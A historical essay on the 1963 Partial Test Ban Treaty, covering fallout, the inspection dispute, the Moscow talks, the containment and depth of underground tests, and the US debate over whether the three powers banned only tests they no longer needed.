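# The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty: Did the Leaders Ban Only What They No Longer Needed?

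## What did the 1963 treaty ban, and how was it reached?

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty (American writers usually say "Limited"), the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963 and continued testing underground, which the treaty still allowed. France and China refused to join, and the Chinese government said the three powers meant to preserve their nuclear monopoly. Did the three powers ban only tests they no longer needed because they could test underground? Anyone who proposes limits on artificial intelligence can expect the same question from those who are behind in developing it.

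A nuclear test is an explosion that a government sets off to gather information. Weapon designers learn whether a new device works and how much energy it releases. This energy, called the yield, is measured in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons) of TNT. Military planners learn how blast, heat and radiation affect ships, bunkers, missiles and radio links. In the 1950s most tests were atmospheric, meaning they took place in the open air on or above the surface. An underground test takes place in a sealed tunnel or shaft, so that the rock contains the explosion. Whether the three powers still needed the tests they banned depends a good deal on how much they could learn from underground ones.

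### Fallout

Fallout is the radioactive dust that an atmospheric test leaves. The fireball vaporises the device and, if it is near the ground, also draws up soil or coral. The vapour condenses on the particles, which the wind carries until they fall, the heavy ones within hours and the finest after months or years.

The American "Bravo" test at Bikini atoll in March 1954 showed the public how dangerous fallout could be. According to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the designers expected a yield of about eight megatons and got about fifteen. The fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and to the people of a nearby atoll. One of the crew died, and Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, have no doubt that radiation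 played a part. By their count, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958.

Nuclear tests contaminated food with strontium-90, a fission product that behaves chemically like calcium. Rain washes it onto pasture, cows eat it with the grass, and it passes into their milk. A child's body then builds it into growing bone, where it gives off radiation for decades. According to the JFK Library, radioactive deposits were found in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American weapons development, denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its own internal studies had raised questions about strontium-90 in food. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study by two American health bodies, which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused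 more than 11,000 deaths.

Eisenhower and Kennedy both felt the pressure, partly out of concern for reputation. In May 1954 Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". When Kennedy approved a new atmospheric series in April 1962, he asked for a short interval between announcement and explosion, to keep publicity down. According to a note of the meeting quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, everyone except the president thought that radiation in milk was "no real problem". Fallout gave governments a strong reason to stop testing in the open air but almost none to stop testing underground, so the public's main demand was for a limited ban that might have suited the leaders anyway.

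### From the first talks to the record year

Talks among the United States, Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union began in May 1955 in a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. The Soviet Union proposed ending tests as part of a much larger disarmament plan. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003), that plan would also have closed every foreign military base, which Washington could not accept while it was defending Western Europe. Until January 1959, the United States and Britain also insisted on linking an end to testing to other measures, chiefly a halt to producing uranium and plutonium for bombs.

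The two sides disagreed early on about verification. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Eisenhower in October 1956 that a ban needed no inspectors because no state could hide a nuclear explosion. Eisenhower replied that nobody could be sure of detecting any but the largest tests across a territory as large as the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1958 scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to study the question. They concluded that a network of about 170 control posts would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Based on that finding, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year once negotiations opened on 31 October. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain rushed to complete some last tests, and after 3 November none of them tested for nearly three years. France, which had made no commitment to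 stop, exploded its first device in February 1960.

The moratorium came close to producing a treaty. By the spring of 1960, Burr and Montford write, the negotiators had agreed to ban everything except small underground tests, and to suspend those for a time. They had left the number of inspections and the length of the suspension to a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended that chance of a treaty.

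On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. It carried out 31 tests in three months, by the JFK Library's count. They included the largest explosion in history, which the library puts at 58 megatons and ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, puts at 50. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, defended the decision by saying the United States was ahead in weapons development and Moscow could not let it keep the advantage, much the same complaint that China would soon make against Moscow.

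Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded to the first Soviet explosions by proposing to stop only atmospheric tests, without inspectors. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, refused. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the four nuclear powers set off a record 178 explosions.

In August 1962 the Western governments tried again, offering two alternative treaties drafted mostly by two State Department officials, James Goodby and Thomas Pickering. One was comprehensive and included inspections, while the other covered only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Goodby recalls in the ADST interviews that the message to the Soviets was to take one or the other. They took neither, though Khrushchev (1962) wrote to Kennedy on 28 September that he wanted to end tests of all kinds and that there had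 been enough of them, "both for us and for you". The Soviets had also rejected the limited ban in 1961, days after starting their own test series. They accepted the idea only after the two superpowers had tested more than 200 weapons in two years. This is what one would expect if the Soviets were waiting until they had finished such tests, though it does not prove that they were.

### Seven inspections or three

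The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and in their letters at the end of it they wrote of new efforts on arms control. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that he would accept two or three on-site inspections a year. For the next few months, the prospects of a comprehensive ban seemed to depend on whether the two sides could agree on the number of annual inspections.

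Inspections, in which a team would visit the site of a suspected test, mattered only for underground tests. Other states could detect an atmospheric test by collecting the debris that drifted across borders. An underground test sends out seismic waves, but so does an earthquake, and the seismographs of the time could not always tell them apart. In February 1963 William Foster, who headed the American disarmament agency, told the director of the CIA that he expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union, of which other intelligence might explain up to half. According to the director's account, the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), Foster thought the Soviets could explode one kiloton in granite, two in limestone, or ten to twenty in tuff, a soft volcanic rock, without a reasonable prospect of detection, although a blast of that size in tuff might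 leave a visible hollow at the surface. A test or two might go undetected, but his staff believed that a meaningful series would be detected.

On those figures, seven inspections a year would have covered about a third of the remaining 20 to 25 events, and three would have covered fewer than one in six. Neither number would have made detection certain, but the inspecting state would have chosen the most suspicious events, and a state that cheated could not have known which ones.

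The United States had started much higher. Its standard figure in the early 1960s was 20 inspections a year, which it lowered in stages to between eight and ten and then to seven. Confusion over an American offer made the bargaining harder. Khrushchev believed that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had offered two to four inspections in informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, held without an interpreter, and he thought he was accepting that offer. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten.

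The two sides did not agree on what an inspection was. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963) records the definition that the American delegate, Charles Stelle, gave in Geneva on 13 March 1963. Each side would choose which seismic events to inspect on the other's territory. A team of 20 to 28 people, fourteen of them technical experts from the opposing side, could search an ellipse of 500 square kilometres, fly low over it and drill. The host could close off sensitive defence installations. Seven automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, known as "black boxes", would supplement the inspections. Stelle said that Moscow had not responded to any of these proposals.

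At the same meeting, the Romanian delegate said the United States had for years based its demands on faulty earthquake records from the 1930s, and he quoted American senators and officials who had admitted this. He was arguing for an ally, but he had a point. Burr and Montford also judge that American data from the moratorium years, which had seemed to show that the Geneva experts were too optimistic, were wrong.

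Better seismology might not have settled the matter, because each government had other reasons for the number of inspections it would accept. Khrushchev saw inspection as espionage, and later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Goodby and his American colleagues doubted that the Senate would ratify a treaty with three inspections, though they thought five might pass, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay that draws lessons from the episode for monitoring AI, calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Foster's estimates support this view, since they give the odds of catching a cheat but cannot determine what odds are good enough.

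### Ten days in Moscow

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced that the three powers would meet in Moscow, and pledged that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Khrushchev praised the speech. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, the limited treaty he had refused the year before. Each side could monitor those environments with its own instruments, so leaving out underground tests removed the dispute over inspectors.

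Kennedy told his envoy, veteran diplomat Averell Harriman, to seek the most comprehensive treaty he could get. The Western teams did not expect much. Harriman's *Telegram 233 from London, July 12* reports that they agreed to discuss a full ban at least long enough to make clear that it was still their preferred goal. The discussion lasted one afternoon, at the opening meeting on 15 July. Khrushchev said that he would not accept a single inspection, not even the two or three he had offered the previous winter. He compared American assurances about spying to those of a cat that promises to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. According to *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman replied that he saw no real value in a long argument on the point.

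Later in the same conversation, Khrushchev came close to conceding what China would allege. He said there had already been enough tests to give an adequate basis for building up forces and continuing to produce weapons. He also said the ban would not stop the arms race but would satisfy the public that nobody was contaminating the air any further, which he called a big thing. He was then pressing for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, so he had a reason to make the test ban look small without one. Even so, his remarks fit what he had written to Kennedy ten months earlier.

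The remaining negotiations went quickly because the two sides could work from the draft of August 1962, which allowed peaceful nuclear explosions by agreement and let members withdraw. The Soviets disliked both provisions, and on 17 July the Americans gave up peaceful explosions in return for the right to withdraw. Khrushchev dropped the non-aggression pact and his draft's reference to France as a party. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, ten days after the talks began.

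### The terms

Article I bans every party from testing nuclear weapons, or carrying out "any other nuclear explosion", in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. This includes explosions for civil engineering, because nobody could reliably tell them from weapon tests. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, assured the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that the treaty did not prevent the use of nuclear weapons in war.

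The article also covers "any other environment" if an explosion there causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territory of the state that conducts it. This is the only restriction on underground tests, so a state may conduct as many as it likes, at any yield, if the debris stays within its borders. A further paragraph forbids parties to cause, encourage or take part in a forbidden explosion anywhere, so a party cannot help a non-member to test in the open air. The treaty created no inspectors and no control commission.

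The treaty has unlimited duration, but Article IV lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Amendments need a majority of all members that includes the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which gives each of the three a veto. In the preamble, the three said they sought to end all test explosions "for all time" and would keep negotiating to achieve this.

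The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October 1963. Any state could join, and dozens signed on 8 August, including India and Israel. West Germany, whose possible nuclear ambitions worried Moscow, signed on 19 August, and the government on Taiwan signed for China four days later. The State Department lists 108 signatures, but none from France, a nuclear power since 1960, or the People's Republic of China, which exploded its first device in October 1964.

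## How far could underground tests replace atmospheric ones?

The treaty allowed its members to test only underground, so how much it limited them depended on how much they could learn there. The United States had been studying this since 1957. On 26 July of that year, its scientists fired a small device, code-named Pascal-A, in an open shaft about 150 metres deep in Nevada. A column of fire shot out of the top, but the ground kept in about nine-tenths of the radioactive material. In September they fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device, in a sealed tunnel. According to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the Rainier team wanted to keep all the radioactivity underground and to see whether instruments could still collect useful data. They succeeded at both, and five more tests the next year confirmed that designers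 could develop weapons this way.

### What happens in an underground test

Designers usually test a new warhead in a vertical shaft. Campbell, Diven and colleagues described in *Field Testing* how the Los Alamos weapons laboratory did this in 1983. The equipment had improved a good deal since 1963, but the steps were much the same.

Drillers first bore the hole, which takes six to eight weeks. In the 1980s the holes were between 1.4 and 3 metres wide, and the deepest went down more than 1.6 kilometres. A crane then lowers a tall metal rack that carries the device, its firing equipment and the instruments. Some of the instruments have a clear line of sight to the device through a straight pipe. Miles of cable connect the rack to recording equipment in trailers on the surface, a few thousand feet from the hole. Finally the crew fills the hole with sand, gravel, concrete and epoxy, which is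 known as stemming. Solid plugs at intervals force any rising gas sideways into the surrounding rock, where the pores absorb it.

The device releases its energy within about a microsecond. Gamma rays and neutrons reach the detectors first, and the detectors record how fast the reaction grew and how strong the radiation was. In one instrument, radiation from the burning fuel passes through a tiny hole in a thick shield and forms an image of the fuel on a fluorescent screen, and a television camera transmits the image. The explosion usually destroys the sensors and cables within a fraction of a millisecond, but the data have already left, since a signal travels a kilometre of cable in about five microseconds.

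The rock responds much more slowly. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's chapter *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, the explosion vaporises the canister and the nearest rock within tens of milliseconds, and the hot gas begins to push out a cavity. The cavity reaches its full size after a few tenths of a second, when the pressure inside has fallen to about the weight of the rock above. Meanwhile, a shock wave travels outward, crushing rock until the wave weakens into a seismic wave. Once the wave has passed, the compressed rock springs back and locks around the cavity like the stones of an arch. This squeezed shell closes cracks and stops new ones from opening.

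After a few seconds, the molten rock begins to pool at the bottom of the cavity. As the gas cools, it can no longer support the roof, and the rock above falls in within hours, or sometimes days or months. If the collapse reaches the surface, it leaves a saucer-shaped crater. The steam condenses on the cold rubble, leaving little pressure to drive radioactive gas upward.

After the explosion, most of the radioactive products end up in the solidified melt, so a crew drills back down to collect samples, and chemists work out the yield from their composition. In atmospheric tests, scientists had also measured yield by filming how fast the fireball grew. Underground they can't film it, but they can time the shock wave through the ground instead.

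### Sealing the explosion in

In 1963 engineers knew that they could contain an underground explosion but did not fully understand why. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the first attempts to explain it went little further than a "mystical magical membrane", and physicists needed more than a decade of underground testing to develop a proper theory. Campbell and colleagues, who were testers themselves, maintain that by 1963 the laboratories understood containment well enough for the United States to sign the treaty with confidence. The record of 1962 casts some doubt on this. In June a 2.9-kiloton test, Des Moines, leaked about 11 million curies of radioactivity from a tunnel 200 metres down, while a one-kiloton explosion in the open air would have released about 10 million.

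The Des Moines test was buried deeper than engineers' later rule would have required, so depth alone did not guarantee containment. Engineers also had to seal the tunnel or shaft and choose the right rock. In December 1970 the Baneberry test vented so badly that monitors tracked its radioactivity as far as the Canadian border. Investigators later blamed waterlogged clay, a buried ledge of hard rock and a nearby fault.

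The treaty was less strict than the engineers' standard, since a leak that settled in Nevada did not violate it. This helped states with large, empty territories, such as the United States and the Soviet Union.

### How deep, and how big

The volume of rock that an explosion vaporises and crushes grows roughly in proportion to its energy. The radius of that volume, and with it the safe depth, therefore grows only with the cube root. After Rainier, engineers set the depth in feet at 300 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. They put this formula to the test with Blanca on 30 October 1958, and Blanca vented. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), the official American list, gives it a yield of 22 kilotons and a depth of 301 metres, which is somewhat deeper than the formula required. The engineers then added a few hundred feet as a safety margin. By the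 1980s they used 400 feet in place of 300, or in metric units:

depth ≈ 122 metres × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3)

They also set a minimum depth of 183 metres, because a statistical study had found that shallower tests leaked about twice as often, even when they were equally deep for their explosive yield.

| Yield | Cube root of the yield in kilotons | Depth by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 1 | 122 m (in practice at least 183 m) |
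| 150 kilotons | 5.3 | about 650 m |
| 1 megaton | 10 | about 1,220 m |
| 10 megatons | 21.5 | about 2,630 m |
| 58 megatons | 38.7 | about 4,720 m |

The 150-kiloton row matters because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to that yield. The last row uses the JFK Library's figure for the largest Soviet explosion of 1961. Engineers derived the rule from much smaller tests in Nevada, so the bottom two rows show only the scale of the problem.

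The depth required grows with the cube root of the yield, so a thousand times the yield needs only ten times the depth, but a megaton hole was still difficult to make. The early holes were only about 60 centimetres wide, too narrow for many devices. At Pahute Mesa, the part of the Nevada site best suited to large tests, the rock is dry down to about 640 metres, almost exactly the depth for 150 kilotons. A megaton hole would have had to continue through nearly 600 metres of wet rock, where crews must line the shaft at extra expense. Any hole also had to be deep enough for the highest yield the device could physically produce, which could be far more than expected. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the expected yield of the Bravo test at about six megatons (the State Department's history gives eight) and the actual yield at fifteen. Allowing for an increase from six to fifteen megatons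 makes a hole about 36 per cent deeper.

The site was also about 105 kilometres from Las Vegas. A large underground explosion shakes the ground like an earthquake, and engineers predicted that the biggest tests would do more damage to buildings than the government would accept.

In 1962 the United States tested far larger weapons in the atmosphere than underground. In June it carried out a 67-kiloton underground test, its largest up to then, at a depth of 408 metres. That same month, a device dropped from an aircraft near Christmas Island in the Pacific yielded 7.65 megatons, more than a hundred times as much. Sedan, a 104-kiloton test that year, was also below ground, but it was designed to blast out a crater and moved 12 million tons of earth.

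Underground tests of about a megaton became possible for the United States only in the late 1960s. In January 1968 the government fired a device of between 200 kilotons and one megaton in central Nevada to see whether the area would suit large tests. In October 1969 it tried out Amchitka, an island off Alaska, with Milrow, an explosion of about a megaton. Cannikin followed there in November 1971, with a yield officials gave as "less than five megatons". It was the largest underground test the United States ever carried out, but no more than a third the size of Bravo.

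### What designers could learn underground

A warhead finishes reacting long before the rock around it can affect the result, so an underground test gives much the same information as a test on a tower. Designers need to know whether the device works, how much energy it gives for its weight, and how changing a part affects it. According to Campbell and colleagues, small changes in mass, shape or material had produced surprises that only full-scale tests revealed. They add that no laboratory experiment could substitute for testing a complete thermonuclear weapon, in which a fission explosion sets off fusion. Designers could answer these questions underground at any yield that engineers could contain.

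Even the treaty's opponents agreed that underground tests were useful for design. In April 1963, arguing against a comprehensive ban, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) warned Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, that the Soviet Union could use secret underground tests to develop fusion weapons and most of the components for new tactical and anti-missile weapons. The Chiefs had an interest in making Soviet cheating sound productive, but American laboratories could openly do the same work.

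Testers could also study some weapons effects underground. The official list shows American tests for this purpose in February and June 1962, one in a shaft and one in a tunnel. In later decades, engineers put missile nose cones, communications equipment and even whole satellites in chambers along a tunnel. Radiation reached them through a pipe, and fast-closing shutters then stopped the debris. Engineers could also dig a large cavity and set off a device on its floor to learn how a surface explosion shakes a missile silo. Most of this had not yet been done in 1963. A single test of this kind could take up to a year of mining, with three shifts a day.

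### What still needed the open air

On 16 July 1963, while Harriman was negotiating in Moscow, the Joint Chiefs set down for McNamara what a limited ban would deny the United States. They considered the treaty militarily disadvantageous and so had reason to make the list long, but most of the entries hold up against what testers could and could not do at the time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) names:

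- very high yields, from 10 to 100 megatons;
- some effects on hardened missile bases, including the electromagnetic pulse;
- the reliability of the systems that carry warheads through enemy defences;
- the design of effective and economical defences against ballistic missiles;
- the effects of tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on the battlefield;
- training exercises with tactical weapons.

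The depth rule supports the first item. A 10-megaton test would need a hole more than two and a half kilometres deep, and a 58-megaton test would need one nearly five kilometres deep. Nobody was going to dig that for a wide, heavy bomb in 1963. The Chiefs were also worried about lower yields. They wrote that the treaty would restrict American progress on weapons of up to 10 megatons unless the United States found a site for megaton explosions.

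The electromagnetic pulse is a burst of radio energy, produced when gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of the air, that can disable electrical equipment. At high altitude the pulse can cover a huge area, and underground explosions cannot reproduce it at that scale. In August 1958 the United States launched two 3.8-megaton devices by rocket from Johnston Island in the Pacific and exploded them at 77 and 43 kilometres. These tests gave only hints of the effects, and more rocket tests followed in 1962. Campbell and colleagues concede that even in 1983 underground tests could not show all the ways a pulse interferes with power grids, communication links and satellites.

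Underground tests could meet only some of the needs of missile defence. A defender needs to know what an explosion high above the ground does to an incoming warhead, and also to other warheads, radar and radio, which called for tests in or above the atmosphere. The defender also needs a warhead, and the underground test Cannikin tested the one for the American Spartan anti-missile system. In 1963 the Chiefs were right about the effects but too pessimistic about the warhead.

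A whole-system trial checks that everything works together, from launch to explosion. On 6 May 1962 the submarine USS Ethan Allen launched a Polaris missile with a live warhead, which exploded over the Pacific at about 3,350 metres. Five days later the navy fired a rocket-borne anti-submarine nuclear weapon and exploded it under water. Because a missile cannot fly in a shaft, testers limited to underground explosions have to fire the warhead there, fly the missile with a dummy, and infer that the two will work together. The Chiefs expected pressure for occasional full trials to grow.

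Losing troop exercises mattered least for technology. The army had held some in Nevada in the 1950s to prepare soldiers for what it called "the atomic battlefield". Underground tests could not replace them, though it is debatable whether an army should expose its soldiers to fallout for practice.

### Who had underground experience by 1963

| State | First underground test | Underground tests by 5 August 1963 |
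|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 July 1957, Nevada | about 110 |
| Soviet Union | October 1961, Kazakhstan | 2 |
| France | November 1961, Algerian Sahara | 4 |
| Britain | 1 March 1962, Nevada | 2 |
| China | none | 0 |

The American and British entries come from the official list. The U.S. Department of Energy counts 815 American underground tests, of which 683 took place after 1963. That leaves 132 by the end of 1963 and 89 by the end of 1962. These counts include a few shallow explosions meant to dig craters. If the 1963 tests were evenly spaced through the year, about 110 had taken place when the three powers signed the treaty. The British total excludes four joint experiments in 1963 because they took place on the surface. The Soviet and French entries are the figures that histories of testing usually give, and they should be treated with a little more caution.

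On these counts, the United States had conducted some fifty times as many underground tests as the Soviet Union, and in their July memorandum the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected its greater experience to give it an initial advantage underground. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1989 that the Soviets accepted the limited ban because their own experience had convinced them that they could continue testing underground. Moscow may well have believed this, but two explosions were weak evidence for it. If the Soviet Union lost little by giving up atmospheric tests in 1963, the reason was more likely the large test series it had just completed than any mastery of underground testing.

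France had already carried out more underground tests than the Soviet Union, so inexperience with the method cannot by itself explain why it stayed out of the treaty. Britain had no underground test site of its own. It had carried out both its underground tests in Nevada, with American permission, and the first leaked radioactivity beyond the site boundary. China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon.

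### The cost

Burr and Montford call underground testing more expensive but give no figures, and a fair comparison is difficult because the two methods have different expenses. An underground test needs a deep shaft or a more expensive tunnel, tons of filling, long cables and a second round of drilling to collect samples. In the late 1980s, testing at the Nevada site cost about $810 million a year for more than twelve tests, or less than $70 million each. That average includes the site's fixed costs and the cost of the strict safety rules that followed Baneberry, so it is a poor guide to costs in 1963.

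Atmospheric tests were not always cheap either. A state could drop a bomb from an aircraft to see whether it worked, but detailed measurements required towers, barges or balloons. American crews built towers up to 213 metres tall, and by the end of the atmospheric period a tower routinely carried 100 tons of equipment. The Pacific tests took two years to plan and required camps, power stations and laboratories on remote islands. Expense was one reason the United States had opened the Nevada site. Underground testing was also quicker to restart. When the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961, the Americans carried out an underground test within two weeks, but they needed until late April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests.

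Inexperience also made underground testing more expensive. Campbell and colleagues admit that the Los Alamos staff spent their early years reinventing drilling methods that the industry already had, and that collecting samples after a test once took more than a month, compared with less than a week by 1983. Los Alamos could at least hire from a large domestic oil industry. A state starting later, with fewer drillers and a tighter budget, would have had to pay for much of the same learning before its underground tests were as useful as the atmospheric ones it gave up.

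## Did the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain still need the tests they gave up?

Underground tests could replace much of what the three powers gave up, but not all of it. Whether the rest mattered depends on what each government still wanted to learn in August 1963. A state has outgrown a method when a substitute lets it give the method up with little loss. American officials argued all summer over whether this was true of the United States and of the Soviet Union. They left a full record, but nearly everyone in it wanted the Senate to vote a particular way. Moscow held no public debate, so the evidence about the Soviet side consists of a few remarks by Khrushchev and much American guesswork.

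### McNamara's testimony

On 13 August McNamara told senators from three committees that the treaty would confine Soviet tests to underground, where testing was harder and more expensive and where the United States had much more experience. This, he said, would "retard Soviet progress and thereby prolong the duration of our technological superiority". The journalist I. F. Stone quoted these words in The New York Review of Books in May 1970, citing page 105 of the printed Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings.

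The passage is the best single piece of evidence for the charge that the leaders wrote the treaty to suit themselves, but it doesn't show that the United States no longer needed the tests it gave up. McNamara claimed that the ban would hurt the Soviet Union more than the United States. A country can gain from banning something it still needs if its rival needs it more. In his next sentence, which Stone also quotes, McNamara said that a properly inspected ban on all tests would serve the purpose "still better". So he did not think the American advantage came from keeping underground tests legal, and he expected a larger advantage from banning them too.

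McNamara argued that the United States could do without the banned tests. According to Time's *Defense*, a long report on the hearings, he conceded that the Soviet Union was ahead in weapons of tens of megatons. It had exploded a device he put at 60 megatons, which he thought its designers could turn into a 100-megaton weapon, and the treaty would stop the United States from developing one. But he said American designers could build a 50- to 60-megaton bomb for the B-52 without more tests, and could develop a 35-megaton warhead for the Titan II missile with underground tests. By the engineers' depth rule, a full-scale test of that warhead would need a hole about four kilometres deep, so he must have meant that designers could test parts or smaller versions and scale up, which would leave them less sure of the result.

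American generals did not much want very high-yield weapons anyway. On 11 September, Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, quoted General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as saying that very high yields had "very little, if any, military significance" (*Mr. Fulbright. The On-Site Inspections*, Congressional Record, 1963). Fulbright told the Senate that leading military and civilian experts had considered giant weapons in 1954 and decided against them. If so, this lack of interest predated the treaty and was not invented to win support for it.

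The arithmetic supports the generals. The area that blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so five 10-megaton bombs flatten about as much as one 100-megaton bomb, with half the total energy. Time exaggerated when it claimed that two would do almost as much damage. Against hardened targets, accuracy matters more than yield. The distance at which an explosion can crush such a target grows only with the cube root of its yield, so landing 20 per cent closer to the target helps a missile as much as doubling its warhead's yield. Engineers could improve accuracy without any nuclear tests.

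McNamara was less convincing about missiles. He named six things a missile defence depends on, including reaction speed and the ability to tell warheads from decoys. Only two involved atmospheric tests. One was the warhead, which designers could develop underground. The other was resistance to blackout, the disruption of radar and radio that follows a nuclear explosion high above the ground. On blackout, he said only that the United States would "design around the remaining uncertainties". He also admitted uncertainties about the concrete silos protecting the Minuteman missiles. No nuclear test had shown for certain that the silos would survive an attack, and in 1963 underground tests could resolve only part of that question.

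### The Joint Chiefs' objections

In their memorandum to McNamara of 16 July, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed the tests that a limited ban would deny the United States and compared the two sides' losses. They judged that the Soviet Union would lose less, even if it did not cheat, because its testers probably already knew things that the Americans did not about weapons of 10 to 100 megatons, the effects of medium-sized ground explosions, the electromagnetic pulse, and both attacking and defending with missiles. McCone (1963), the director of the CIA, took a similar view of the largest weapons in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone*. He told McNamara on 2 July that a test ban would preserve a Soviet lead in yields from 13 to 100 megatons.

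Under criteria drawn up by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a treaty was acceptable only if the Soviet Union did not hold a militarily significant lead in nuclear technology at ratification and could not gain much by testing in secret. The Chiefs found "reasonable doubt" that the treaty met either condition. They thought the Soviets could probably hide occasional explosions of up to 20 kilotons over remote parts of the southern hemisphere, at altitudes between 10 and 50 kilometres. Kiloton-sized tests under water and a rare, very large test in outer space might also escape notice.

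McNamara answered the last of these in his testimony. He said that a test in deep space would take years to prepare and could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that within two months the United States planned to launch satellites that could detect one. He claimed only that the Americans would almost certainly detect any test worth carrying out.

The Chiefs summed up the treaty as "militarily disadvantageous", but the rest of their memorandum sounds less hostile. They admitted that the size of the disadvantage was hard to assess. They expected the United States to have an initial advantage in underground testing, and thought that enough of it would keep the laboratories busy and their best scientists employed. They also preferred a limited ban to the comprehensive one that Kennedy was still offering, because it had fewer objectionable features and carried fewer risks. But they found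 no military reason to sign, and wrote that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could put such a treaty in the national interest.

General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, the force of long-range bombers and missiles, told senators in a secret hearing that the treaty was "not in the best interests of the U.S.", Time reported. Senator John Stennis, whose subcommittee on military preparedness heard him, said Power doubted whether the United States could or would keep its "present undisputed superiority". Power's objection therefore assumed that the Americans were ahead. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, told a Senate subcommittee that the Soviet Union was ahead in missile defence and that the ban would interfere with American work on it. Fulbright said that every witness before his committee except Teller thought the United States was superior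 in nuclear weapons and that the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks.

Stennis was not persuaded. On 6 September, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications of the Partial Test Ban* (1963), he called the net military disadvantages "serious and formidable" and announced that he would vote against the treaty. Senator Strom Thurmond worried more that the Soviets could secretly prepare a new test series, break the treaty on a date of their choosing and repeat the gains he believed they had made by ending the moratorium in 1961. He called the treaty a case of "heads, they win, and tails, we lose", according to the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963).

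General Curtis LeMay was head of the air force and one of the Joint Chiefs, who had endorsed the treaty by then. Senator Russell Long told Thurmond that LeMay would have advised against it if someone had asked him before the president committed the country. Long was guessing, and he shared Thurmond's view. At the hearings, in remarks that Stone quotes, LeMay said he expected the military budget to go up as a result of the treaty.

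### The four safeguards

On 9 July, six days before the talks opened in Moscow, Kennedy met in the Oval Office with McNamara, Taylor and Vice President Lyndon Johnson to discuss the Chiefs' opposition to a test ban, according to the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum (2007), which released a tape of the meeting. The Chiefs had agreed in advance to the American proposals, but Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, thought they had taken the test ban for "only a diplomatic pose" that would come to nothing. McNamara then went through the treaty with them point by point over several days.

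On 12 August the Chiefs issued a statement that noted their concerns but supported ratification, according to a summary in the State Department's *August 1963*, a list of that month's documents. Taylor told the senators that the disadvantages were "not so serious as to render it unacceptable". In return the administration promised four safeguards, which Taylor read into the record:

- "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, to improve American weapons in every area that mattered militarily;
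- modern weapons laboratories, with enough research to attract scientists and keep them;
- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly, if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty;
- better means of detecting violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Three of these safeguards were already in the July memorandum. In it, the Chiefs had asked for underground testing at a rate that would ensure continued progress and for readiness to test in the atmosphere, and they had named active laboratories as a benefit of testing underground. So the safeguards were more the terms on which the Chiefs had all along thought a limited ban tolerable than last-minute demands. The first was the most important because the treaty only allowed the United States to test underground, and Kennedy now promised the Chiefs that it would do so intensively.

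The third safeguard was the hardest to keep. Thurmond reminded the Senate that in March 1962 Kennedy had called it "impossible of execution" to hold top scientists and large laboratories on standby for tests that might never happen. An active underground programme partly solved this problem because it kept the same scientists at work.

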